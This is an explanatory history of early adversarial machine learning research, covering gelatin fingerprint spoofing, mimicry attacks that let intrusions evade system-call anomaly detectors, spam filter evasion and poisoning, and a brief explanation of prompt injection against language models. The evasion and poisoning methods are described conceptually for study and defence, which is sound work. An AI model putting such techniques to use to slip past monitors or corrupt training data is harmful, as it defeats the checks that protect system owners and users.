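# Early academic warnings about attacks on machine learning, from 2002 onward, and why industry dismissed them

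## What a learning system is and how it can be attacked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on software that learns from data, and of defences against them. An attacker can supply data that lead the software to a wrong answer, either while it is learning or afterwards, without breaking into a computer or finding a flaw in its code. Academic researchers demonstrated such attacks from 2002 onward, first on fingerprint readers and programs that detect break-ins, then on spam filters, and in the following decade on malware detectors and image classifiers. Most companies that built or bought learning software did little about the findings for more than fifteen years. Some practitioners publicly defended that choice, arguing that real attackers had easier methods.

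A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most of the systems the researchers attacked were classifiers, which sort inputs into classes such as spam and legitimate mail.

### A filter that adds up word weights

Biggio (2025), in *Wild Patterns*, a keynote lecture at a security conference, explained the basic attack with a spam filter small enough to work by hand. The filter has a list of words, each with a weight. An incoming message becomes a row of numbers, 1 for each listed word that occurs in it and 0 for each that does not. These numbers are the message's features, the measurements on which the decision rests. The filter multiplies each feature by the weight of its word and adds up the results:

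score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If the score is above zero, the filter blocks the message. If it is below zero, the message goes through.

Nobody types the weights in. They come from training, which Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, describe in its standard form. People label a collection of past messages as spam or legitimate. An algorithm then searches a permitted family of functions for the one with the smallest total error on that collection:

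f* = argmin Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

xᵢ stands for the features of the i-th message, yᵢ for its label, and ℓ for a loss function, which measures how wrong an answer is, often as the squared difference between the answer and the truth. The family of functions has to be fairly simple, and sums of word weights are among the simplest. Without a limit on complexity, the algorithm could pick a lookup table, which repeats the correct label for every old message but is useless for a new one.

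Biggio's message is a share tip from 2007 that promises readers their first winning stock of the year. The table gives the weights and the features before and after the spammer alters the message.

| Word | Weight | Original message | Altered message |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| bang | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| portfolio | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| winner | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| year | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| university | −3 | 0 | 0 |
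| campus | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **+6** | **−1** |

The original scores +6, so the filter blocks it. The spammer can lower the score in several ways that still give a human reader the same share tip. The spammer first writes "St4rt" and "b4ng". Neither is on the list, so both features drop to 0 and the score falls to +3, which is still too high. Then the spammer adds "campus" at the end, which lowers the score by another 4 to −1, and the message passes. Adding "campus" without the misspellings would have left the score at +2, but adding both "campus" and "university" would have got the message through with no misspelling.

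Each message can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per word. The messages that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, which separates the messages the filter blocks from those it lets through. The spammer moved a message across this boundary with as few changes as was convenient. Calculating those changes in advance requires the filter's weights, and an attack that uses such inside knowledge is called a white-box attack. A spammer who doesn't know the weights makes a black-box attack, by guessing which words look innocent or by sending trial messages to see which arrive. The same two moves are still used against more complex filters. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) covers changes to words and single characters against filters built on deep neural networks, the many-layered classifiers that now dominate the field.

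The filter made no mistake by the standard of its training, because "campus" really was a sign of legitimate mail in the collection it learned from. It failed because it relied on an assumption that Barreno and colleagues call stationarity, which is that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Kearns and Li point out in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, a theoretical paper from 1993, that under this assumption a learning algorithm can neglect examples that almost never appear in training, because they will almost never appear later and so will add almost nothing to the error rate. A share tip that mentions a campus is one of these rare examples until a spammer sends a million of them. Even 99 percent accuracy on last month's messages doesn't rule out the filter misclassifying every one of them.

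Mail also changes for innocent reasons, and engineers retrain filters to keep up, but these changes don't particularly tend to hit a filter's weak points.

### Evasion, poisoning and the ordinary bug

The spammer's attack on the toy filter is an example of evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained system misjudges it. Poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing. The older terms, used in the papers from 2006 to 2011, are exploratory for evasion and causative for poisoning. Biggio and Roli's 2017 survey *Wild Patterns*, whose title Biggio reused for the keynote, treats the old and new terms as equivalent. This is roughly right, although Barreno and colleagues also classed attacks that only probe a system for information as exploratory.

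The toy filter can also illustrate poisoning. Suppose that it retrains every night on the messages its users report as spam. A spammer sends out junk stuffed with "campus" and "university", users report it, and the weights of both words gradually rise. If "campus" rises from −4 to 0, an honest notice containing "campus" and "year" that used to score −3 now scores +1, and the filter blocks it. If enough legitimate mail disappears, people will switch the filter off, which may have been the spammer's goal. A more patient attacker could instead shift the boundary just far enough to let one particular message in.

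Defending against evasion can make the other attack easier. The natural defense is to retrain often, so that the system soon learns a weight for "St4rt". But a system that keeps learning from incoming data also lets outsiders keep influencing what it learns. Barreno and colleagues noted this in 2006 and added that a gradual attack of this kind may be hard to detect.

Evasion and poisoning are not bugs in the usual sense. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an ordinary bug as a programmer's mistake that someone finds and fixes with a patch, a small, local change to the code. In the toy filter, no line of code is wrong. Setting the weight of "campus" to zero by hand would stop the spammer from exploiting it, but the filter would start blocking mail from the campus, because it relies on the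 same weight to let that mail through.

Larger systems show the same trade-off, with greater losses. Lohn and Hoffman cite a competition to harden image classifiers against small alterations of the picture. The winning entry needed additional training on more than a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and the alterations still fooled it more than half the time. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those of modern cryptography, and engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Many of these defences have soon failed. In one study that NIST cites, researchers bypassed 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

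In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form that asks for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this completely by writing queries so that the database never interprets the input as an instruction. In prompt injection, the corresponding attack on a language model, the attacker places text in material that the model processes, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this attack may never be completely preventable, because the model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in division between data and instructions.

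Some conventional computer flaws are also hard to fix. Lohn and Hoffman mention Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws whose fixes came slowly and made the machines slower. But these were exceptions, and people in computer security expected patches. Fixes for learning systems are normally partial and have drawbacks, so a security team that reports a flaw and waits for a patch may wait indefinitely.

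### Who had learning systems in 2002

Around 2002, spam filtering was one of the few places to try such attacks. Spam detectors were among the first security applications of machine learning, and *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) observes that they were therefore among the first to be attacked. Researchers had been testing filters that learn from word frequencies since at least 2000.

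Machine learning was also used in intrusion detection, though mostly in research. An intrusion detection system is software that watches a computer or network for signs of a break-in. Traditionally, an expert wrote rules for recognizing break-ins, but the rules often missed new kinds. Several research groups therefore proposed systems that learn, including some for anomaly detection, which means learning what is normal and raising an alarm at whatever differs from it. The third use was fingerprint matching, where a device decides whether the finger on the sensor belongs to an enrolled user.

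"Industry" loosely covers three groups of companies that responded to the research differently. Some sell security products, such as virus scanners or mail filters. Others run online services and fight spam and fraud on their own platforms. The rest, by far the most numerous, are ordinary companies that use machine learning in their business and may never have considered that it could be attacked.

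Companies that use machine learning need different threat models, which state what an attacker wants, knows and can change. If a security vendor ships one classifier to every customer, an attacker can buy a copy. Barreno and colleagues raised this problem for intrusion detectors, noting that an attacker with access to the common classifier can test an intrusion in advance, and one that gets past it will get past every other copy. An online service keeps its classifier on its own machines and can change it overnight, but the classifier learns from users' traffic, including traffic from spammers. An ordinary company that forecasts demand may have no obvious adversary. The charge that industry ignored the warnings could therefore be true of a manufacturer but unfair to a mail provider.

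### When did the field begin?

Many recent papers are written as if research on these attacks began in 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues published their finding that imperceptible changes to a picture could make a deep network misclassify it. They called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". The belief is understandable because almost everything people now read on the subject came later. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years, and NIST puts the number published from 2021 to July 2024 at more than 11,000.

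The 2014 date is right for the name and for deep networks, but it is wrong for the field as a whole. Specialists held a workshop on learning in adversarial environments in 2007, and an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security reached its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio insisted on a slide in his 2025 keynote that the field "Did Not Start in 2014!" He has a stake in the question because he published attacks in 2012 and 2013, but another survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), agrees that researchers who had recently worked on deep networks seem unaware of earlier work.

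Biggio and Roli prefer to date the field from 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed a contest between a spam filter and a spammer who adapts to it. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek followed in 2005. The 2004 date is right if the field requires a trained classifier, an opponent who responds to it, and a published analysis of the two together.

The theory of learning from maliciously corrupted data predates 2002. Kearns and Li imagined an adversary who has a fixed chance of replacing each example the learning algorithm requests with anything at all. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the correct answer and the algorithm's internal state. They asked how large that chance can be before learning becomes impossible.

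Their argument describes two worlds that an adversary can make look identical. Suppose a filter must misjudge fewer than a tenth of spam messages and fewer than a tenth of legitimate ones. In the first world, 90 percent of spam is of a common kind and 10 percent is stock tips, while travel offers make up a tenth of legitimate mail. In the second, travel offers are spam and stock tips are legitimate, in the same proportions. For every 100 genuine examples of spam, the adversary adds 10 false ones, taken from whichever of these two kinds is legitimate in that world. In both worlds, the spam collection then holds 90 common messages, 10 stock tips and 10 travel offers. The adversary treats the legitimate collection in the same way. No algorithm can then tell the two worlds apart, however fast it is and however many examples it gets, and if it guesses wrong, it misjudges a full tenth of both spam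 and legitimate mail.

Ten false examples in 110 is about 9 percent. In general, if ε is the permitted error, the share of malicious examples must stay below ε/(1 + ε) for nearly any learning problem of interest. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), a paper in the same line of theory, contrasts adversarial noise with "benign" noise, which only flips labels at random. For many problems, learning can tolerate benign noise at any rate below one half.

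The work could also be dated earlier than 1993, because Kearns and Li presented a shorter version of *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* at a conference in 1988. They credit the model of malicious errors to Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*. NIST cites the 1988 version as an early instance of evasion. This must be a mistake, because the adversary in the paper tampers only with training examples, not with the inputs of a finished system. The paper is a forerunner of research on poisoning, and Barreno and colleagues called it the earliest theoretical work they knew of on learning in the presence of an adversary.

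Kearns and Li's theorem was not clearly a warning about attacks. They had in mind a teacher who sometimes errs, unreliable transmission lines and faulty hardware, and they used an adversary as a mathematical device to cover the worst that such accidents could do. According to NIST, the first poisoning attack came in 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures of computer worms. An engineer who read the theorem in 1993 would have learned that bad data can defeat any algorithm, but would have had little reason to expect anyone to supply bad data deliberately soon.

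The case for 2002 as the starting date depends on what counts as learning. Biggio and Roli acknowledge that Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint systems with fake fingers "even earlier" than 2004, but they do not start the field there. A fingerprint reader classifies, but its training may amount to little more than storing a template of the owner's finger. The intrusion detectors that other researchers defeated in the same year fit the definition better because they had learned normal behaviour from data, although the people who attacked them thought of themselves as working on computer security. 2004 is probably the better choice for a history of the discipline, but 2002 has the stronger claim for a history of what companies could have known, because that year people carried out actual attacks in the lab, and their targets included devices that anyone could buy.

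## The first warnings, 2002: fingerprint readers and intrusion detectors

*Importance of Open Discussion on Adversarial Analyses for Mobile Security Technologies* (Matsumoto, 2002), a talk at a telecommunications security workshop in Seoul, explained how to fool fingerprint readers with fake fingers cast in gelatin. Tsutomu Matsumoto and his colleagues at Yokohama National University tried the fakes on 11 commercial readers, from makers including Compaq, NEC, Siemens and Sony, and all 11 accepted them.

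Seven of the readers were optical and measured how the ridges and valleys of a finger reflect light. The other four measured differences in electrical capacitance. Silicone rubber fingers already worked on many optical readers, but capacitive ones usually rejected them. Gelatin is electrically much closer to skin than silicone is. Matsumoto measured a moisture content of 23 percent and a resistance of 20 megohms per centimetre in a gelatin finger, compared with 16 percent and 16 megohms per centimetre in a live one. Silicone was too dry to give a reading.

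### Two ways to make a mould

The simpler method needs the owner's finger. Matsumoto softened a modelling plastic in hot water, pressed a live finger into it, let the mould set and filled it with liquid gelatin. The process took about 40 minutes.

The other method needs only a print left on a glass. Matsumoto made the print visible with glue, photographed it through a digital microscope, cleaned up the picture in Photoshop and printed it on transparent film. He then used the film to etch a mould of the ridges into a circuit board of the kind hobby shops sell. One board cost 320 yen and had room for ten moulds.

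For each reader, the researchers counted how many of 100 attempts succeeded. *This hacker's got the gummy touch* (Lemos, 2002), a report for the technology news site CNET, put the acceptance rates at 70 to 95 percent for directly moulded fingers and 80 to 100 percent for those made from lifted prints. The difference may mean nothing, since five people lent their fingers for the direct moulds but only one supplied the lifted print. The figures in the full scientific paper, *Impact of Artificial "Gummy" Fingers on Fingerprint Systems* (Matsumoto, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2002), differ somewhat, but it also reports "extremely high rates" on all 11 devices.

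### Sensor or learning system?

A fingerprint reader goes through some of the same steps as a spam filter. In *Gummy and Conductive Silicone Rubber Fingers*, a summary from later in 2002, Matsumoto describes how a reader extracts features from the owner's finger at enrolment and stores them as a template. When someone tries to get in, the reader extracts features from the finger on the sensor and compares them with the template. Nine of the 11 readers compared minutiae, the points where ridges end or fork, and two compared whole patterns.

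A good gelatin copy has the same minutiae as the original, so the matching software correctly reported a match. The sensor failed because it could not distinguish gelatin from skin. Unlike the spammer who exploited "campus", Matsumoto did not have to find a weak point in anything the software had learned. Better training of the matcher would not have helped either, because a matcher strict enough to reject a perfect copy would also reject the owner. On a narrow definition, then, this was an attack on a sensor and not on machine learning.

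The distinction is less clear when a reader also checks whether the finger is alive. It then has to classify inputs as live or fake, and an attacker can look for a fake that it classifies as live. Two Sony readers accepted gelatin fingers even though their specifications listed a live-finger check. Later in the year, Matsumoto tried fingers made of silicone rubber, with carbon black mixed in to make them conduct electricity. Two optical readers that had accepted the gelatin fingers rejected these, apparently because of their colour.

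Matsumoto also tested what happens when someone enrols a gummy finger. An employee who enrols a copy of a friend's finger can get in with the copy, and the friend can get in with the real one. This crudely resembles poisoning, because it corrupts the stored data that the fingerprint reader uses for later decisions.

His general argument applies to learning systems as much as to sensors. He called for "adversarial analysis", meaning that testers should measure a system's resistance to fraud as well as its accuracy. An impostor who puts his own finger on the reader tests only its accuracy, and a low error rate in such tests is little evidence that the reader would stop a deliberate forger.

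### The manufacturer's reply

Vance Bjorn, chief technology officer of the fingerprint-security company Digital Persona, said in Lemos's article that "none of this came as a great surprise" except Matsumoto's claim about how easy it was. Bjorn called the method a fairly elaborate process that had worked in a laboratory. He said it could steal only one person's fingerprint and did not give broad access as some security flaws do. Manufacturers could also measure temperature, electrical resistance, colour change and perhaps a pulse, he said, and a fake that passed all four tests would be very complicated to make. But companies wanted "a very quick tap to access", and it was up to customers to "drive the need" for anything more.

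The weakest argument in the reply is that the result was no surprise. If manufacturers already knew that artificial fingers worked, they had mostly kept it from their customers. Matsumoto and his co-authors had found live-finger checks described in patents, but sellers usually didn't say whether their products included them. And the ease of the attack, the one thing that did surprise Bjorn, was the main finding.

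Bjorn is partly right about the laboratory. Lifting a print requires a microscope, some skill with images and a reasonably clean print. The direct method requires none of these, but it does require access to the owner's finger. Bruce Schneier, chief technology officer of the security company Counterpane, had first reported the study in his newsletter, where he described $10 of ingredients and the equivalent of a home kitchen.

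The argument about scale is much better. Someone who finds a flaw in a popular program may be able to attack every computer that runs it. A gummy finger works only for one person's accounts, so the attacker has to get another print and make another finger for the next victim. Most criminals would find easier ways to make money. This is less reassuring for a person whose finger unlocks something valuable, and Matsumoto pointed out that people can replace a stolen password but not a fingerprint.

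Bjorn was also right that countermeasures were possible, but they didn't help people who already owned readers without them. Measuring resistance alone would have been a poor test because gelatin's resistance was so close to that of skin. Measuring four properties at once should be considerably harder to fool, but Bjorn cited no experiment on this, and the example of the two Sony readers was a good reason to run one.

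The remark about customers explains why manufacturers had not added the checks. Every additional check will sometimes turn away the rightful owner. The trade magazine eWeek described the same trade-off for biometric devices generally, saying that narrow tolerances make a device more secure but also more annoying. A company might sensibly accept a small risk of fraud to spare its staff a daily nuisance. But it can only make that choice if it knows the risk, and the sellers had kept quiet about the attack and were not publishing the relevant tests. Waiting for customers to demand protection was therefore a poor policy. Matsumoto asked manufacturers to test their products against artificial fingers and publish the results.

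Fake fingers remained a problem. *No Thumbs Up in Pictures*, a later study, reports that even beginners can use them to fool fingerprint readers, and that smartphones are a greater concern because their sensors scan only part of the print.

### Runs of six system calls

The intrusion detectors that researchers defeated in 2002 had learned much more than a template. They monitored system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. Stephanie Forrest's group at the University of New Mexico had developed the approach in the 1990s by analogy with the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from intruders. In *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) trace the comparison between computer security and the body's defences to 1972, when the term "computer virus" appeared.

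During training, the detector monitors a program in normal use and stores every run of six consecutive system calls. Afterwards it counts any run of six that is not in the store as a mismatch, and it raises an alarm when there are enough mismatches. A mail program that suddenly opens a file, starts listening for network connections and launches a copy of itself, for example, will produce several runs that it has never produced before. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, found that short sequences of calls distinguished normal from abnormal behaviour well in several common Unix programs.

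Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked whether an intruder could do damage using only runs of system calls that were already in the detector's store. They assumed that the intruder knows how the detector works, can guess most of its store by running the same software on another machine, and has already taken control of a program without setting off an alarm. The last assumption is plausible because a common way to take over a program is to overflow one of its memory buffers, which involves no system call for the detector to see.

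Call A the set of all sequences of system calls, or traces, that the detector accepts. Call M the set of all traces that do the harm the intruder wants. The attack can go unseen if and only if

A ∩ M ≠ ∅

which means that at least one trace belongs to both sets.

A toy detector shows how this can happen. Suppose there are only three system calls, a, b and c, and the detector uses a window of two instead of six. In training it has stored the pairs ab and bc. An intruder does harm by making call a and later call c. The trace "a c" raises an alarm because the pair ac is not in the store. But if b has no effect on the intruder's plan, the intruder can insert it, and the trace "a b c" raises no alarm because both of its pairs, ab and bc, are in the store.

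The only solution is abc, because it is the only trace in both M and A. M contains every trace with one a, a later c and any number of b's before, between and after them, such as ac, abc, abbc and babc. Apart from single calls, A contains only ab, bc and abc, since any other trace would include a pair that the detector has not stored.

On a real computer, nearly any system call can serve as b. For example, an intruder can ask to open a file that does not exist. The request fails and has no effect, but the detector counts the call as if it had succeeded because it does not check the result. Wagner and Soto found six calls that an intruder could not neutralize this way, and four of those would rarely hinder an attack. The detector also does not check what a program asks for, so opening a harmless library looks the same as opening the password file. An intruder can wait until the program is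 about to open any file and substitute another.

Some damage requires no system calls. Wagner and Soto imagined a hijacked mail program that changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from the company's chief executive. They thought an intruder could do only limited harm to the rest of the computer without system calls.

With a window of six, finding a trace in both sets by hand would be very tedious, but it is a standard problem in automata theory. Whether the detector accepts a call depends only on the previous five, so it can be drawn as a network with one state for each run of five calls, an arrow for each stored run of six, and a permanent alarm state that all other moves lead to. M can also be drawn as a network, and a computer can then combine the two and search for a path that completes the attack without reaching the alarm state. In Wagner and Soto's experiments, each search took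 less than a second.

### The test on pH

Wagner and Soto tried the method on pH (short for "process homeostasis"), a descendant of the New Mexico detector that also slows down programs that behave abnormally. Somayaji and Forrest had presented pH in 2000, in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, as a system that could detect and stop intrusions. Wagner and Soto trained it for two days on a file server that handled hundreds of large downloads. They then chose a published attack on the server more or less at random and confirmed that pH detected it.

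Their first attempt to disguise the attack failed. The original attack made 15 system calls, but nine of them repeated one step and could be merged into a single call, leaving seven. They let the search program insert any number of ineffective calls around these seven, but it found no version that the detector would accept, because three of the seven calls caused a mismatch wherever they occurred.

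They therefore changed the attack by hand. The original gave the intruder an interactive command line. The new version wrote an account with full privileges straight into the password file and used an existing directory instead of creating one, which avoided the three troublesome calls. This time the search found a trace. It was well over a hundred calls long, but only eight of them carried out the attack. Finding it took a few hours of trying variations, not counting the time to write the software. The trace caused no mismatches, so pH would not have stopped it even if set to raise an alarm at a single mismatch.

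But Wagner and Soto did not build a working exploit or run one against a machine protected by pH. Instead, they checked the trace with stide, a stricter detector from the same New Mexico group, and reasoned that pH would accept anything stide accepted. They acknowledged that the test covered only one attack on one server program, under one operating system and with one detector. They also acknowledged that they had not measured how well an intruder could predict the store on someone else's machine, or how many security flaws would give an intruder enough control to run such a long trace. They concluded that the risk was real but could not say how large it was.

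Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) had already filled part of this gap the month before. *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits* presented a full implementation of a mimicry attack on stide. They worked independently of Wagner and Soto and used a different method, which started from the detector's blind spot.

The blind spot came to light when researchers asked why the detector's window should be six calls long. The New Mexico group had chosen six by experiment, because shorter windows missed one of the break-ins in their recordings. Another team was surprised to find that a window of two worked just as well on its own data. Tan and Maxion's *Why 6?*, also from 2002, explained the difference with what it called minimal foreign sequences, which never occurred in training although all their shorter parts did. Suppose that in training the toy program sometimes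 made the calls ab and at other times bc, but never abc. Then abc is a minimal foreign sequence of length three, and a detector needs a window of at least three to notice it.

In the break-in that had required a window of six, the shortest minimal foreign sequence had length six. That window size was therefore specific to one set of recordings and might not be enough to detect the next attack. If an intruder can make every foreign sequence longer than the window, the detector finds nothing unusual. Tan and colleagues modified existing attacks to exploit this.

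### The reply from the detector's own group

Before Wagner and Soto published, Anil Somayaji, who had built pH, suggested in his July 2002 dissertation that evading it might be possible in principle but would be difficult in practice. Wagner and Soto needed only a few hours, which is evidence against his view, but he may still have been right about the difficulty because they did not produce an exploit.

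Four years later, Inoue and Somayaji (2006) gave a fuller reply in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* They accepted that mimicry attacks work but argued that they matter no more than false alarms or the range of attacks a detector can catch. They wrote that people install virus scanners, firewalls and buffer overflow protections, even though a determined attacker can get past them, because they stop a good deal without being too much trouble. Anomaly detectors were far less accepted, which Inoue and Somayaji attributed to the training the detectors require and the false alarms people expect from them, not to mimicry.

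They also argued that attempts to fix this weakness were causing more false alarms. After 2002 researchers made detectors more precise by having them record more about each call, such as where in the program it came from or what it requested. This can work. One detector that examined these details caught Wagner and Soto's attack, because calls made only as padding tend to make odd requests. Wagner and Soto had themselves recommended watching these details. But the more a detector records, the more often legitimate behaviour looks new to it and sets off a false alarm.

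Some researchers avoided the false alarms by using a program's code, rather than training, to work out what the program could legitimately do. Such a detector will miss an attack that misuses code the program already contains. Inoue and Somayaji's example was an old flaw in the mail program sendmail. An attacker could make sendmail give up on delivering a message and save it to a particular file. If the attacker had put a link to another file there, sendmail would overwrite that other file with the message. A detector built from sendmail's code would accept every step because the code allowed it, while one trained on normal use might detect that sendmail was doing something rare.

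According to Inoue and Somayaji, only one of the attacks in the original New Mexico experiments could reasonably have used mimicry. This is a fair point about those experiments, but they dated from 1996 and some of the attacks were older still, so the count is weak evidence of what intruders were doing ten years later.

The same two researchers measured the trade-off in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences* (Inoue and Somayaji, 2007). Stide stores whole runs of calls. For each call, pH keeps separate lists of which calls have come one place earlier, two places earlier, and so on, so it accepts combinations that never occurred together. They compared the two methods on recordings of a program that looks up internet addresses. With a window of six calls, storing whole runs produced about nine false alarms a day, and pH's method produced about one every four days. But the stored runs covered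 958 different sequences, while pH's lists allowed more than nine million. Much of what reduces false alarms also gives an intruder more sequences to hide in.

They proposed to make up for this with longer windows, in which the detector ignores some positions chosen at random. An intruder who does not know which positions count would have to make the whole window look normal. They conceded that no window is long enough to catch an attack that imitates a complete trace the program produces.

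Inoue and Somayaji's reply is better than Bjorn's, because they supported it with published measurements. It explains convincingly why so few people used these detectors, but it defends the detectors less convincingly. A virus scanner that misses new viruses still catches the old ones, which is what people buy it for. Anomaly detection's main attraction was that it could catch new attacks, and the people who can write new attacks are also the most likely to be able to disguise them. Attacks were also getting easier to disguise. Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, developed an automated method against the more precise detectors, and Parampalli, Sekar and Johnson (2008), in *A practical mimicry attack against powerful system-call monitors*, looked for a method that did not depend on finding a long and complicated trace.

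### What success would bring

Wagner and Soto did not expect intruders to bother with mimicry while hardly anyone used such detectors. They forecast that a detector that became popular would fail, because attackers would begin to evade it routinely. Many attacks come from ready-made scripts, so once a script's author had worked out the disguise, everyone who used the script would benefit.

The attack they had picked at random offered some support for this. It included steps to escape from a "chroot jail", a weak protection that confines a program to one part of the file system. The same steps appeared in many scripts for unrelated flaws, apparently because attackers copied them from one another. Attackers had started to include the escape by default once enough servers used the protection. The forecast went untested for the detectors themselves in those years because, by Inoue and Somayaji's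 account, few people had adopted them even by 2006.

Wagner and Soto also complained that intrusion detection research lacked cryptography's practice of trying to break new designs. Cryptographers accept that one must learn to break codes before one can make good ones, and they judge many new systems by how well they withstand determined attacks. Designers of intrusion detectors often tested them only against popular attacks, which had not been designed to evade those detectors. Wagner and Soto asked that every future paper proposing a detector include a detailed analysis of how an attacker might evade it, and that designers release their code so that others could try. They had wanted to examine several other detectors in 2002, but they could get the full source code only for pH.

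## Getting past spam filters: the theory of evasion, 2004 and 2005

John Graham-Cumming attacked his own software, as Wagner and Soto had wanted the designers of intrusion detectors to do. He had written POPFile, a free program that learns to sort each user's mail, and at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004 he explained how to beat it. He trained a second filter to find the words that would get a spam past the first.

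POPFile is a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time. It adds up word weights as the toy filter does, and it gets each weight by counting:

weight of a word = ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and P(word | legitimate) is the same share for legitimate mail. A weight of −4 for "campus" therefore means the word is about 55 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. The method is naive because it treats each word as independent of the others, so an innocent word counts in a message's favour even if it is unrelated to the rest of the text.

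### One filter against another

Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, revisited the two attacks he had presented. In the first, which he called a passive attack, the spammer adds random words to a short spam and never finds out whether it got past the filter. Only 0.04 percent of these messages got through.

The second attack was active, meaning the spammer gets feedback. Each message again contained random words, but also a web bug, a tiny image that the recipient's mail program fetches from the spammer's server when displaying the message. A request for the image showed that the message had arrived, and Graham-Cumming then trained the second filter on the words it contained. After sending 10,000 spams to one user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam through.

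He considered this attack impractical. It took 10,000 messages to learn the words for one person, and it failed if the mail program did not load remote images. In *POPFile vs. POPFile*, a blog post about the talk, Atwood noted with relief that a Windows XP update made Outlook Express block such images from unknown senders. Microsoft made the change for a different reason, to stop spammers from confirming that an address was in use.

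The words were also specific to the victim. In *spam classification breaker*, an online discussion among programmers that February, one contributor found it strange that the words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". Another replied that such words are one reason personal filters are hard to beat, and guessed that Graham-Cumming had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. The programmer Skip Montanaro suggested that a spammer could collect words from the victim's web pages and public posts instead of sending 10,000 messages. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied that he had tried this and that it worked less well than the web bug, but that his filter rated about 40 percent of the uncommon words he found near his own address online as purely innocent.

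Companies that filtered mail could easily have heard about this. Yahoo, Microsoft and the spam-filtering vendor Brightmail also spoke at the conference, according to *MIT Spam Conference* (johnseq, 2004), a set of notes on the webcast. Graham-Cumming himself worked in the industry. The slides for his November 2004 talk, *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, list him as research director of the Anti-Spam Task Force at Sophos, a security company.

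### Common words instead of random ones

In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, a 2004 paper from the University of California, Davis, Wittel and Wu agreed that Graham-Cumming's active attack was too much work against one user, but added that it might be worthwhile against a large group sharing one filter. Their own experiment tested passive attacks. They reasoned that random dictionary words had failed because filters count few of them as innocent, and that common English words should do better.

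They took a two-line advertisement for a spyware remover and added 10 to 400 words to it, making 1,000 versions at each length. They ran the versions through two free filters, CRM114 and SpamBayes. CRM114 caught every one, and the common words tended to raise the spam scores it gave.

SpamBayes, which can also mark a message "unsure", did much worse. With 50 common words added, it marked 984 of the 1,000 messages "unsure" and caught the other 16. With 100 words it passed 943 as legitimate, and with 200 it passed them all. Random dictionary words were less effective, but adding 400 of them still got 858 messages through. Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement helped only a little, and 735 of the messages with 100 common words still passed.

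The result puzzled people who worked on SpamBayes. In *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a thread on the developers' mailing list, Montanaro (2004) pointed out that common words should have had nearly neutral scores, which SpamBayes ignores. Meyer (2004), in the same thread, repeated the test with the same common words and described his results as worse. With only ten words added, SpamBayes caught 142 of 1,000 messages and was unsure about the rest. But the filter had given Meyer's unaltered advertisement a spam score of 0.93, compared with 1.0 in the original experiment, so the added words did not have to lower the score as far.

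Other critics objected that the test messages had hardly any header information, which most such filters rely on heavily. The experiment also used only one advertisement. It is good evidence that a passive attack can work against a popular filter, but poor evidence of how often such attacks would succeed.

### Filtering as a game

Both studies tested particular tricks. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and three colleagues, all at the University of Washington, asked what the spammer's best trick would be and how a filter should respond to it.

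Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which both players can gain and lose. The spammer gains from each spam that gets through but loses something with each change, since a heavily altered message sells less. The filter's owner gains from each correct verdict and loses from each wrong one, and blocking a legitimate message does far more harm than letting in a spam. The owner may also have to pay to measure each feature. This expense is negligible for email, but Dalvi and colleagues also had in mind uses such as counter-terrorism, where gathering each piece of information can be expensive.

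Dalvi and colleagues analysed three moves in the game between a filter's owner and a spammer. First, the owner trains a naive Bayes filter on mail that nobody has tampered with. Then the spammer finds the best way to alter each message that this filter blocks. Finally, the owner builds a new filter that expects those alterations. Game theorists would normally look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues rejected this approach because the number of possible strategies is astronomical and because an equilibrium assumes a perfect opponent.

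For the second move, they define the gap as the amount by which a message's score exceeds the threshold. Each possible change has a cost and a gain, which is how much it lowers the score. The spammer has to

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to total gain ≥ gap

A message's "minimum cost camouflage" is the lowest-cost set of changes that gets it past the filter. The spammer uses it only if it costs less than delivering the message is worth. Finding it is generally a version of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit. An exact solution is hard to compute, but rounding the weights makes the problem fast to solve. If every change costs the same, the spammer can start with the changes that do the most to make the message look legitimate.

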